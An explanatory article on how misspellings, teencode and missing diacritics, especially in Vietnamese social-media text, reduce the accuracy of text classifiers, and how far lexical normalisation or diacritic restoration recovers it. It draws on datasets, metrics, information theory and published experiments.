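# Non-standard spelling, missing diacritics and text classifiers: how much accuracy is lost and whether normalising the input restores it

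## What non-standard spelling, diacritics and normalisation are

Text classification assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use it to try to separate spam from legitimate mail, social networks to look for hate speech in comments, and companies to tell pleased customers from angry ones. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, and what they learn depends on how those examples are spelt. People writing online mistype and abbreviate words, invent spellings, and often leave out accent marks in languages that use them.

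A non-standard word is one written in a form that standard spelling does not accept. The usual remedy is normalisation, which means rewriting such words in standard spelling before classification. How much accuracy a classifier loses to non-standard spelling, and how much of it normalisation restores, depends on the kind of irregularity and on which of the several operations called "normalisation" is applied.

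### Types of non-standard word

There is no agreed classification of non-standard spellings. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes one scheme with three categories and another with fourteen. *A Weakly Supervised Data Labeling Framework for Machine Lexical Normalization in Vietnamese Social Media* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) uses four categories: spelling errors, abbreviations, teencode and missing diacritics. Lengthened words could reasonably be added as a fifth.

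The most familiar type is the spelling error, or typo, in which two neighbouring letters change places ("ncie" for "nice") or a wrong letter replaces the right one ("nite"). In Vietnamese, a typo may change only a diacritic, as in "suy nghỉ" for "suy nghĩ" (thought). An abbreviation saves keystrokes, as in "mng" for "mọi người" (everyone). Teencode is the playful respelling that young Vietnamese writers use among themselves, such as "chầm zn" for "trầm cảm" (depression). Some spellings can be classed as either teencode or abbreviation. The very common "ko", for "không" (no), is an abbreviation in the scheme just described, but *ViSoBERT* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a language model for Vietnamese social media, treats it as teencode. A lengthened word repeats a letter, as in "gìiiiii" for "gì" (what). A word may also lack its diacritics, as in "goi" for "gói" (package).

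Some of these spellings are accidental, such as typos, and others are deliberate, such as teencode. Lengthening is usually deliberate too: an English speaker who writes "wow" with a dozen o's wants to sound more surprised. Sperduti and Moreo note that some sociolinguists prefer "spelling variation" to "misspelling" because a writer may depart from the norm to signal membership of a group, represent a dialect or get past a censor. Missing diacritics can be accidental or deliberate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to typing slips, lack of time and the wish to soften a sensitive word, but the reason can't be identified from the spelling alone. The distinction matters for classification because accidents can occur almost anywhere in a sentence, whereas a writer using a deliberate disguise applies it to the word that would have given them away.

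Experimenters also distinguish natural misspellings, which they find in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program inserts into clean text. Synthetic errors are convenient because the clean original is available for comparison, but they may not resemble the errors people make when typing.

### What a diacritic does

A diacritic is a mark added to a letter, such as an accent, a dot or a hook. Diacritics matter much more in some languages than in others.

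Vietnamese is among the languages that rely most on diacritics. Seven of its alphabet's 29 letters include a mark (ă, â, ê, ô, ơ, ư and đ), and five further marks show the tone of a syllable. A sixth tone has no mark. A vowel can carry both kinds of mark, as in "nhất" (first). An "a" typed without marks may therefore stand for a, ă or â in any of six tones, which makes 18 written forms.

Dropping diacritics can turn a harmless word into an insult. The ViSoBERT paper by Nguyen and colleagues lists the five toned forms of the syllable "ngu", each a separate word: "ngú", "ngù", "ngụ", "ngủ" and "ngũ". Wiktionary defines the bare form, *ngu*, as "stupid; idiotic; moronic", *ngủ* as the verb "to sleep", and *ngũ* as the Sino-Vietnamese reading of the character for "five". Someone who types "di ngu" for "đi ngủ" (go to bed) has therefore typed the word for "stupid". A Vietnamese reader will normally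 work out the meaning from context, and a hate speech classifier has to do the same.

Spanish also requires accents, but it has fewer of them and they convey less information. *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2024), an opinion piece on how software handles diacritics, uses a sample sentence from *Don Quixote* in which seven of the 33 words have a mark. A Spanish reader would still follow it easily without the marks. In a short Vietnamese message announcing that a phone package has expired, "gói st5k đã hết thời gian sử dụng", six of the seven syllables, excluding the product code, have at least one mark.

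Arabic and Hebrew have diacritics for vowels, but writers normally omit them outside religious and teaching texts, and readers supply the vowels themselves. Text without vowel marks is therefore standard in both languages. (The dots that distinguish Arabic consonants are part of the letters and are compulsory.) A program that adds vowel marks to Arabic or Hebrew gives the classifier information that writers normally leave out, whereas one that adds missing diacritics to Vietnamese restores the standard spelling.

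### Three kinds of normalisation, and stripping

*Unicode normalisation* changes how characters are encoded. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows two encodings of the same accented letter. For example, é can be one character, or a plain e followed by a separate "combining" acute accent. The two look identical on a screen, but an ordinary string comparison treats them as different, as Gorman and Pinter point out. Unicode normalisation converts all text to one of the two encodings. It follows fixed rules, without guesswork, and takes very little computation. It does not correct misspellings, so "ko" remains "ko".

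Nguyen and colleagues define *lexical normalisation* as transforming an utterance into its standard form word by word, without reordering. In their example, "hôm nay t ko đi học" becomes "hôm nay tao không đi học" (I'm not going to school today). One written unit may become several, as when "kt" expands to "kinh tế" (economy), and several may become one, as when "ch ó" becomes "chó" (dog). Spelling correction is narrower and deals mainly with unintended typos, while lexical normalisation also covers slang and abbreviations. Both require somebody to decide what the standard form is, which is not always obvious, since "labor" and "labour" are both standard, depending on the country.

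*Diacritic restoration* adds missing marks without otherwise changing the letters, turning "di ngu" into "đi ngủ". Unlike Unicode normalisation, it requires guessing. The vowel in an unmarked "ngu" may be u or ư, in any of six tones, and only the surrounding words indicate which of the twelve written forms is meant. For Vietnamese, restoration is part of lexical normalisation, since an unmarked word is one type of non-standard word, but researchers also build systems that only restore diacritics.

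*Stripping diacritics* is the reverse of restoration, and developers often do it on purpose when preparing text for a model. The standard method, described by Gorman and Pinter, splits each accented letter into a base letter and a separate mark, then deletes the marks. One reason to do this is to make words match when some writers use accents and others do not. However, it also makes different words match, such as the words for "sleep" and "stupid". The software library Hugging Face Tokenizers performs this step in components called "normalizers", so "normalised" input in a paper may mean text with its marks either restored or removed.

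Some marked letters, including the Polish ł and the Vietnamese đ, have no Unicode decomposition into a base letter plus a mark. Stripping diacritics by decomposition therefore turns "đi ngủ" into "đi ngu", while a person typing without marks writes "di ngu". Experiments that simulate unmarked Vietnamese typing need an extra rule for đ.

### From comment to label

Most classifiers in this field now have two main parts, a subword tokeniser and a pre-trained encoder. One example is ViSoBERT, which Nguyen and colleagues built from Vietnamese comments on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Suppose it has to decide whether the comment "e cảm ơn anh" (thank you), followed by two emoji, is hate speech. The first word, "e", is a non-standard abbreviation of the pronoun "em".

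The tokeniser cuts the comment into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which for ViSoBERT holds about 15,000 entries. Here the pieces are "e", "cảm", "ơn", "anh" and the emoji, with a marker at each end of the comment. The tokeniser splits any word that is not in the vocabulary into smaller fragments, which often happens to misspelled words. It then replaces each piece with a number, its position in the vocabulary. These numbers contain no information about spelling, so "cảm" and "cam" become two unrelated entries.

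The encoder replaces each number with a vector, a list of 768 values that represents the piece, and passes the vectors through twelve layers. Each layer adjusts every vector using the others, so the vector for "ơn" comes to reflect the "cảm" before it. The encoder learned to do this in pre-training, when the developers hid 30% of the pieces in each sentence and trained it to predict them. The pre-training text therefore determines which spellings the model has been trained on. PhoBERT, an earlier Vietnamese encoder, was pre-trained on Wikipedia and news, where "ko" is rare.

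A small final layer turns the encoder's output into one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score, which should be "harmless" for "e cảm ơn anh". During fine-tuning, researchers adjust this layer and the encoder together on labelled comments. Normalisation, if used, comes before all these steps and changes only the string that enters the tokeniser.

### The Vietnamese datasets

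Researchers at the University of Information Technology in Ho Chi Minh City built the four datasets that most of the Vietnamese evidence is based on. The same university produced ViSoBERT and the normalisation framework quoted above, so the experiments are unusually easy to compare, but less independent than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

| Dataset | Material | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
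| UIT-VSMEC | Facebook comments | 6,927 | Enjoyment 1,965; Disgust 1,338; Other 1,291; Sadness 1,149; Anger 480; Fear 395; Surprise 309 |
| ViHSD | Facebook and YouTube comments | 33,400 | Clean 27,624; Hate 3,514; Offensive 2,262 |
| ViHOS | Comments from ViHSD | 11,056 | 26,467 marked spans in 5,360 comments; no spans in the other 5,696 |
| ViSpamReviews | Reviews on shopping sites | 19,870 | No spam 14,609; Non-review 3,446; Brand only 1,533; Fake review 282 |

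UIT-VSMEC is the emotion dataset. Its labels are six basic emotions from the psychologist Paul Ekman, plus "Other" for comments with a different emotion or none (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019, *Emotion Recognition for Vietnamese Social Media Text*). For example, "Ảnh đẹp quá!" (The picture is so beautiful!) is labelled Enjoyment.

Luu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2021) distinguish two kinds of abuse in ViHSD, the dataset presented in *A Large-scale Dataset for Hate Speech Detection on Vietnamese Social Media Texts*. An offensive comment contains harassment or profanity but attacks nobody in particular, while a hateful one targets a person or group. The difference can depend on a single pronoun, and commenters often abbreviate pronouns. Agreement between human annotators on a sample of 202 comments, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.52. Luu and colleagues attribute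 part of the disagreement to abbreviations and slang that one annotator knew and another did not. Some of the labels are therefore presumably wrong, and normalising the comments will not correct them.

In *ViHOS*, Hoang, Luu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the exact spans of text that make a comment hateful or offensive, rather than only label the whole comment. About half of the spans are one syllable long, so a single altered syllable can be the entire span to detect. The comments come from ViHSD, so results on the two datasets do not independently confirm each other.

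*Detecting Spam Reviews on Vietnamese E-commerce Websites* (Dinh, Luu and Nguyen, 2022) divides the spam in ViSpamReviews into fake reviews, reviews of the brand or seller only, and texts that do not review the product at all. One example of the last type is full of words like "shopppppp", which the writer stretched to make the review longer, so its odd spelling is a clue to the label.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

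Accuracy is the share of comments that a classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the rest, as in ViHSD. The ViHSD test set, the part held back for scoring, has 6,680 comments, of which 5,548 are clean, 688 hateful and 444 offensive. A program that labels every comment "clean" has an accuracy of 83.1% but finds no hateful comments.

Macro-F1 exposes such a program. For each class, precision is the share of comments given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of comments deserving the label that receive it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

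F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, whatever the size of the class. The program that labels everything "clean" has a precision of 0.831 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.907. Its recall and F1 are both 0 for "hateful" and "offensive", so its macro-F1 is 30.2%.

Real models show a smaller version of the same gap. The best model Luu and colleagues tried, a multilingual version of the encoder BERT, reached 86.88% accuracy and 62.69% macro-F1. Its accuracy is less than four points higher than the useless program's, but its macro-F1 is twice as high.

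Some papers instead report weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size and so behaves more like accuracy. The program that labels everything "clean" would score 75.4%. The two kinds of F1 are easy to mix up. Ho and colleagues report 59.74% as the weighted F1 of their best emotion model, but the benchmark *SMTCE* (2022) lists the same number as macro-F1.

Small classes make macro-F1 unstable. The UIT-VSMEC test set contains only 31 Surprise comments. Classifying one more of them correctly can raise the macro-F1 over all seven emotions by roughly 0.4 points, so a one-point gain after normalisation may come from two or three comments.

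## Why altered spelling misleads a classifier, and what normalisation can repair

Altered spelling can mislead a classifier because the tokeniser may break an unfamiliar spelling into fragments, two different words may end up spelt alike, or the classifier may have learned from text in a different spelling. The damage depends on how many other clues the text contains. Normalisation deals with some of these problems better than others, and it can also remove information about the label that the original spelling carried.

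### Fragmentation

A subword tokeniser takes its vocabulary from a sample of text. The most common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in the sample, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words become single pieces, but rare spellings are usually split, and spellings that never occur in the sample always are. For example, "doing" may be a single piece, while "doin" is split into "do" and "in" (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025, *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*). The model then has to learn that these two pieces together mean "doing".

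In the ViSoBERT paper, Nguyen and colleagues ran several tokenisers on a comment that begins "cái con đồ chơi đó mua ở đâu nhỉ" (where did you buy that toy). The comment has 14 syllables, 12 of them with diacritics. They stripped the marks from three of the 12, and then from all 12. The table shows how the tokenisers split four of the words and the number of pieces in the whole comment, excluding punctuation and emoji.

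| Word | PhoBERT, marked | PhoBERT, stripped | ViSoBERT, marked | ViSoBERT, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chơi (play) | chơi | cho + i | chơi | choi |
| đâu (where) | đâu | d + au | đâu | dau |
| cười (laugh) | cười | cu + oi | cười | cu + oi |
| nhặt (pick up) | nhặt | nh + at | nh + ặt | nhat |
| Whole comment (3 or 12 words stripped) | 16 pieces | 20 pieces | 15 pieces | 17 pieces |

PhoBERT probably splits more of the stripped words than ViSoBERT because their vocabularies were built from different kinds of text. ViSoBERT's comes from text that includes Facebook comments, where people often type "choi" and "dau", while PhoBERT's comes from news and Wikipedia articles, whose editors do not. ViSoBERT even keeps the unmarked "nhat" whole while splitting the correct "nhặt". Vocabulary size does not explain the difference, since PhoBERT has about 64,000 entries and ViSoBERT only about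 15,000.

Stripping diacritics can also break up multi-syllable words. PhoBERT has a single entry for the two-syllable word "thanh niên" (young people), but it splits "thanh nien" into "thanh", "ni" and "en". Teencode has a similar effect. PhoBERT splits an eight-word sentence beginning "d4y l4 vj du cko" into 16 pieces, while ViSoBERT, which has entries for "vj" and "cko", splits it into 12.

Fragments would do little harm if the encoder could combine them into a vector close to that of the correct word. Benamar, Grouin and colleagues (2022) tested this in French in *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models*. They drew 100 misspelled words from each of three collections: laws, old medical articles with scanning errors, and customers' emails to an electricity company. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector of each misspelled word and that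 of its correct form. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For CamemBERT, a French encoder, the average similarity between correct and misspelt forms was 0.19 in the laws, 0.39 in the medical articles and 0.27 in the emails. For another encoder, FlauBERT, the figures were 0.15, 0.37 and 0.34. Both models have the correct forms of the words misspelt in the laws in their vocabularies, such as "conditions" for "xonditions", so a whole word was compared with a set of fragments. The medical terms were not in the vocabularies even when correctly spelt, so the right and wrong forms could share some fragments. This may be why their similarity was higher, although Benamar and colleagues caution against comparing the two collections directly.

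The size of a typo was a poor predictor of its effect. CamemBERT's tokeniser splits "dcordialement" and "ccordialement", two misspellings of "cordialement" (regards), into the same pieces apart from the first letter, yet the version with "d" was closer to the correct word in every model tested. Errors at the start of a word were not clearly worse than errors in the middle or at the end for the three words examined.

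These figures are suggestive, but they do not show how many labels a classifier would get wrong, because Benamar and colleagues ran no classification test. Without a similarity figure for unrelated words, it is also hard to say how low 0.19 is. Their remedy, adding part-of-speech tags to the input, raised the similarities to between 0.56 and 0.93, but all nouns receive the same tag, so unrelated nouns may have moved closer together too. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel found that split words often, but not always, have worse vectors than words the tokeniser keeps whole.

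Removing diacritics can reduce fragmentation. Gorman and Pinter counted the pieces that three tokenisers produced from a Spanish, an Arabic and a Hebrew passage. Removing the diacritics from the Spanish passage reduced the count by one with each tokeniser, for example from 57 to 56 with the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa. With the same tokeniser, the count fell from 77 to 26 for the Arabic passage and from 42 to 17 for the Hebrew one. Arabic and Hebrew are usually written without diacritics. A tokeniser fragments a spelling because it is rare in the tokeniser's sample, whether or not the spelling is correct.

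### Collision

When the comment about the toy loses its diacritics, "đồ" (thing) and "đó" (that) both become "do". PhoBERT and ViSoBERT both keep "do" whole, but the two words now share a vocabulary entry, so the encoder starts from the same vector for both. Only the surrounding words can tell them apart. A "do" before "choi" is probably "đồ", because "đồ chơi" means "toy".

Other languages have such pairs too. Gorman and Pinter point out that the Greek words νόμος (law) and νομός (county) differ only in the position of the accent. GreekBERT's developers nevertheless pre-trained this Greek encoder on text without diacritics, so it could not learn the difference from the accent.

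Typos and informal spellings can also be ambiguous. The Vietnamese typo "suy nghỉ" contains a real word, "nghỉ", which means "to rest". In English, "plantin" could be "planting" without its g or a misspelling of "plantain". Some tokenisers add ambiguity by replacing every symbol they lack with the same "unknown" marker. PhoBERT does this to emoji, so the classifier receives the same input for a laughing face and an angry one.

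A developer can fix the fragmentation of "choi" by building a new vocabulary from unmarked text, but a new vocabulary cannot fix the collision between "đồ" and "đó", because both are spelt "do" without their diacritics.

### Train-test mismatch

Suppose every comment in a training set spells the Vietnamese word for "no" as "không", and every comment in the test set spells it "ko". Any young Vietnamese reader knows these are the same word, so the meaning is not lost. But the training set has no labelled example of "ko", so the classifier must rely on whatever its encoder learned about that spelling in pre-training. It could have learned both spellings from the training comments if they had contained both.

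The test text may therefore differ from the fine-tuning text, the much larger pre-training text, or both. For example, PhoBERT fine-tuned on unmarked comments still has an encoder pre-trained on carefully marked articles. In a 2026 version of their survey, Sperduti and Moreo describe misspellings as a serious risk even for the latest large language models, so pre-training on very large amounts of text has apparently not removed the problem.

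Correct spelling can also cause a mismatch with the training data. Gorman and Pinter cite a 2025 study by Buhnila in which BioMistral, a medical language model, defined Romanian medical terms better when the terms lacked their diacritics, as they usually do in everyday writing. Gorman and Pinter also tested MarianNMT, a translation program, on Russian sentences. It mistranslated "падают" (fall) as "grow" when the word had an optional stress mark, but translated it correctly without the mark. A similar verb showed the reverse pattern, so the effect is hard to predict. A normaliser for a classifier should therefore produce text that resembles the training data, even if that text is not correctly spelled.

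### Redundancy

A long article about football contains many words that indicate its topic, so a classifier can miss several of them and still label it correctly. A short comment may have only one such word, and in ViHOS that word is often a single syllable.

Suppose, for illustration, that misspelling makes each clue in a text useless with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. A text with k clues then loses all of them with a probability of 0.2 to the power k, which is 20% for a comment with one clue and about 0.03% for an article with five. Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidental typos but not for words disguised deliberately.

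The evidence that redundancy protects longer texts from misspellings is weaker than the argument for it. Sperduti and Moreo report that some early studies found misspellings to be a minor problem when classifying carefully edited documents by topic, but that the problem was not minor for emails, blogs and text messages. This comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because edited documents also contain fewer misspellings and topic may be easier to predict than emotion or hate.

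### The information limit

Information theory sets a limit on what normalisation can achieve. Let X be a text and Y its label. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the text, and H(Y|X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, the amount that the text reveals about the label:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

A normaliser is a function g that turns X into a new text g(X) without access to the label. For any fixed g, the *data processing inequality* holds:

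I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

The original text is at least as informative as the normaliser's output, because anyone who has the original can run the normaliser on it. But the original cannot always be recovered from the output, because the normaliser may turn two different texts into the same one.

Suppose half of all comments contain "ngủ" (sleep) and are harmless, the other half contain "ngu" (stupid) and are abusive, and nothing else in them is related to the label. The text then provides one bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. If the diacritics are stripped, every comment contains "ngu" and the text provides zero bits. A diacritic restorer cannot recover the lost information, whether it writes "ngủ" in all of the comments, in none or in a random half.

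Now suppose "đi" (go) always precedes "ngủ" and never precedes "ngu". The stripped text still provides one bit, because the presence of "di" distinguishes the two kinds of comment. A good restorer can use "di" to put the right mark back, but this only makes information already in the text easier for the classifier to use.

A restorer that has learned from millions of Vietnamese sentences brings in outside knowledge, but that knowledge is about the language in general, not what the writer meant. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) make the equivalent point about images. They used a denoising program that had learned from 15,000 clean pictures outside the classifier's training set, and note that the inequality still applies.

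Turgeman and Tirer also prove a version of the limit for accuracy. With two classes, no processing of the input can reduce the error rate of the *Bayes classifier*, an ideal classifier that uses the true probability of each label given the text and always outputs the most likely label.

### Why real classifiers can still gain

The proof applies only to an ideal classifier. A real one has limited computing power, has learned from a limited number of examples, and may be given text unlike its training data. Normalisation may help a classifier that has any of these limitations.

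Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with limited computing power. They replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on who is reading. Let V be the set of models that the reader is able to use. For a model f in V, the penalty on a text x with label y is −log f[x](y), which is small when the model gave the right label a high probability. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any model in V can achieve with the text, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

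I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds, but the inequality can fail if V is more limited. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains all the information in the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary language model can extract almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. Replacing the teencode spelling "cko" with "cho" has a similar but much smaller effect for an encoder trained on newspapers, because teencode obscures text much less than encryption does.

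This account does not cover train-test mismatch. Usable information is defined by the best model in V for each form of the text, which in effect assumes that the developer retrains the classifier whenever the spelling changes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information assume that training and test data have the same distribution. A classifier trained on clean text can do far worse on text stripped of diacritics than the usable information would suggest.

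Limited training data matters even when there is no mismatch. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a simple case in which each example is a list of d numbers, drawn from one of two bell-shaped clouds. The classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from N training examples and assigns a new example to the nearer centre. For large d, its error rate is approximately

Q(√S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)))

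where S measures how well separated the clouds are, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. As N grows, the terms containing N disappear and the error falls to Q(√S), that of the ideal classifier. Until then, a larger d means more error, because the classifier has more numbers to estimate from the same examples.

Turgeman and Tirer then apply a processing step that reduces d to a smaller number k while preserving the difference between the clouds. With d = 2,000, k = 1,000, S = 0.5625 and 5,000 examples per class, the formula gives an error of 26.0% before processing and 24.5% after it, compared with 22.7% for the ideal classifier. When the classes have equal numbers of examples, processing reduces the error for every finite N, but the gain shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

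A spelling normaliser also removes variation. When it turns ten spellings of a word into one, the classifier has ten times as many examples of it. But the processing step in the proof discards only variation unrelated to the label, whereas a text normaliser may also discard variation that helps predict the label. Turgeman and Tirer's practical experiments also used images, and cleaning up noisy ones helped a classifier most at intermediate training-set sizes. They set aside mismatch between training and test data as the easy case, where processing that brings the test data closer to the training data is "trivially expected" to help.

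Gorman and Pinter found a small gain from Unicode normalisation when they trained a program to work out the grammatical structure of Hindi sentences, using a collection with inconsistent encodings. Normalising both the training and the test data raised the score from 87.09 to 87.38, or about 2% fewer errors, because the program no longer treated different encodings of the same word as different words.

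### Separating lost information from mismatch

A classifier may do badly on comments stripped of diacritics because the text has lost necessary information or because the classifier was not trained on such spelling. A low score alone is not enough to tell which. Experimenters can distinguish the two causes by varying the training and test text separately, which requires only four conditions. The scores below are invented for illustration.

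| Training text | Test text | Invented macro-F1 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 70 | Score without any spelling problem |
| Clean | Stripped | 50 | Total loss |
| Stripped | Stripped | 62 | Loss that remains after retraining |
| Clean | Restored | 65 | Loss that remains after normalisation |

In this example, stripping diacritics lowers the score by 20 points. Training on stripped text recovers 12 of them, so at least 12 came from the mismatch between training and test text. The other 8 are a rough estimate of the loss due to missing information. This estimate is probably too high, because retraining the classifier does not change its tokeniser or repeat its pre-training. PhoBERT would still split "choi" in two, and its encoder would still have learned mostly from text with diacritics. Pre-training the encoder on stripped text as well would better isolate the effect of missing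 information, but it would take much more compute.

Nguyen and colleagues removed diacritics from "all" of their datasets, apparently from the training and test comments alike. The losses they report therefore probably include little of the effect of training a classifier on comments with diacritics and then testing it on comments without them.

The *share of loss recovered* expresses the benefit of normalisation as a fraction of the damage:

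share of loss recovered = (score after normalisation − score on corrupted text) / (score on clean text − score on corrupted text)

With the invented scores this is (65 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 75%. Retraining on stripped text, with no normaliser, would have recovered (62 − 50) / 20, or 60%. Restoration can score higher than retraining even though restored text cannot contain more information than stripped text, because that inequality limits only an ideal classifier. A real one may use a restored mark more easily than it can infer the intended word from context.

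The share can be negative if over-correction does more harm than the original errors. It can also exceed 100%, for instance if the normaliser corrects irregularities that were present in the "clean" text. It is unreliable when the initial loss is small. If misspelling had lowered the score on UIT-VSMEC by only one point, a single Surprise comment, worth about 0.4 points, would change the share by 40 percentage points. The loss in points should therefore accompany the percentage.

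Comments that were misspelled to begin with have no clean version unless somebody writes one. A study that only compares the raw comments with normalised ones can measure the gain in points, but not what share of the loss from misspelling normalisation recovers.

### When the spelling is itself a clue

So far the altered text has contained at most as much information as the clean text, which is always true when a program strips the diacritics from a clean comment. But spellings that people choose can add information. Someone who writes "niiiiice" tells the reader something that "nice" would not. If the label depends on that extra information, a normaliser that deletes the extra letters makes I(Y; g(X)) strictly smaller than I(Y; X).

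Nguyen and Grieve (2020), in *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, looked for signs of such differences in 14.1 million tweets from London and 269 million Reddit comments. They collected 794 pairs of a conventional and an unconventional spelling, and trained a skipgram model to give each spelling a vector. Skipgram learns only from nearby words and has no access to letters, so if two spellings have similar vectors, people must be using them in similar contexts.

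| Type of variation | Example | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| British and American spelling | flavour / flavor | 0.72 |
| Common misspelling | existance / existence | 0.71 |
| Swapped letters | myslef / myself | 0.66 |
| Neighbouring key | intetesting / interesting | 0.56 |
| Dropped g | goin / going | 0.48 |
| Omitted vowels | grl / girl | 0.48 |
| Lengthening | andddddd / and | 0.46 |
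| Random pair of words | | 0.12 |

The types that are probably deliberate (dropped g's, omitted vowels and lengthening) have the lowest similarities. Nguyen and Grieve suggest that writers use deliberate spellings in more specific contexts. The frequency of a spelling also affects its vector, but the type of variation still significantly predicted similarity after they controlled for frequency. The high similarity for common misspellings also helps to explain the low similarities that Benamar and colleagues found in French. Skipgram never splits a word, and every spelling in Nguyen and Grieve's study occurred at least 20 times in each collection, so the model had a chance to learn what "existance" meant. However, the two sets of figures come from different kinds of model and are not directly comparable.

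Nguyen and Grieve cite earlier work that found lengthening useful for detecting sentiment. They did not measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when a normaliser removes it, but an example with invented numbers shows how the loss can occur. Take 100 comments that contain "wow". In 50 of them the word is lengthened, and 45 of those express surprise. In the other 50 it has its normal spelling, and only 15 express surprise. A classifier given the original spelling labels the lengthened ones "surprise" and the rest "other", and is right 45 + 35 = 80 times. If the normaliser shortens every "wow", no later step can recover the distinction, and the best the classifier can do is label all 100 "surprise", which is right 60 times.

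Spelling can also indicate who is writing. Nguyen and Grieve estimated the ages of Twitter users from their profile pictures and names. Of the sampled users who wrote lengthened words, 17% appeared to be 18 or younger, compared with 10% of those who used the conventional forms. Respellings such as "nuffin" for "nothing" can reflect a dialect. In the Reddit forum ukpolitics, about 95% of the words that are spelled differently in British and American English had the British spelling. Converting everything to one standard removes much of the evidence a classifier could use to identify dialects or authors.

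Whether a spelling is noise therefore depends on what the classifier has to predict. Wegmann and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the label should stay the same whatever the spelling, such as deciding whether two questions are duplicates, from tasks in which the spelling helps to determine the label, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. They pre-trained BERT models with different tokenisers and found that the best tokeniser differed between the two kinds of task. Splitting a word into pieces may even help to identify authors, since a model that receives "doin" as "do" and "in" can learn to recognise the dropped g.

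Normalisation can remove forms that help a classifier. Beliga and Martinčić-Ipšić (2014), in *Non-Standard Words as Features for Text Categorization*, sorted 390 Croatian documents into six equal-sized classes, such as official, literary and scientific, by counting only "non-standard words", which here means numbers, dates, abbreviations, acronyms and similar items, not misspellings. Their best classifier was right about 87% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. They had chosen the documents partly for how many such items they contained, which may have made the task easier. Still, expanding every abbreviation would have removed some of the evidence the classifier used.

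Emotion, hate speech and spam fall between these two kinds of task. "Ko" and "không" should not lead to different labels, but "shopppppp" in a review may be a sign of padding. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why standardising teencode slightly lowered scores on spam reviews.

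## Experiments that remove diacritics

The most direct way to measure how much a classifier relies on diacritics is to remove them and see how far its score falls. Most such experiments have used Vietnamese, where removing diacritics lowered macro-F1 on emotion recognition by up to 18.6 points for fine-tuned encoders and up to 26.4 points for models without fine-tuning. In French, removing diacritics from a tenth of the words lowered the accuracy of large language models by less than one point on average. In languages that people usually write without diacritics, removing them can improve results.

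### Fine-tuned encoders on Vietnamese text

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most complete experiment in their 2023 paper on ViSoBERT. They compared ViSoBERT with the large versions of PhoBERT and TwHIN-BERT, the latter an encoder pre-trained on 7 billion tweets in more than 100 languages. Four of their five tasks use UIT-VSMEC, ViHSD, ViSpamReviews and ViHOS. The fifth is sentiment analysis on SA-VLSP2016, which contains 6,150 texts. Only 12% of these come from Facebook and most of the rest come from the websites TinhTe and VnExpress, so their spelling is fairly standard.

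Nguyen and colleagues removed the diacritics from 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the words in each comment that had them. In their examples, "đồ" becomes "do", so they also replaced đ with d, as a person typing without marks would. The table gives macro-F1.

| Encoder | Marked words stripped | Emotion | Hate speech | Sentiment | Spam reviews | Hateful spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT-large | 0% | 62.55 | 65.14 | 76.22 | 76.88 | 86.56 |
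| | 25% | 57.87 | 61.96 | 73.28 | 75.53 | 85.76 |
| | 50% | 54.02 | 59.40 | 66.46 | 73.10 | 85.62 |
| | 75% | 47.79 | 58.37 | 65.98 | 72.42 | 85.42 |
| | 100% | 43.95 | 55.43 | 62.36 | 71.89 | 86.43 |
| TwHIN-BERT-large | 0% | 61.12 | 65.23 | 76.83 | 77.28 | 86.65 |
| | 25% | 57.42 | 63.14 | 73.11 | 76.32 | 86.02 |
| | 50% | 49.55 | 55.22 | 70.53 | 75.32 | 85.92 |
| | 75% | 44.63 | 52.24 | 67.32 | 75.20 | 85.81 |
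| | 100% | 43.52 | 51.32 | 66.68 | 74.59 | 86.33 |
| ViSoBERT | 0% | 65.88 | 68.77 | 77.75 | 79.06 | 86.80 |
| | 25% | 61.29 | 66.54 | 75.44 | 78.15 | 86.47 |
| | 50% | 60.55 | 65.25 | 74.72 | 77.31 | 86.22 |
| | 75% | 58.13 | 65.12 | 73.97 | 76.17 | 86.02 |
| | 100% | 58.48 | 64.87 | 72.91 | 76.12 | 86.69 |

The paper also lists how far each score falls, but at least one of these figures is wrong. It gives a fall of 12.99 points for TwHIN-BERT on hate speech with all diacritics removed, but the scores differ by 13.91. The correct figure for 75% removal is 12.99, so this may be a copying error.

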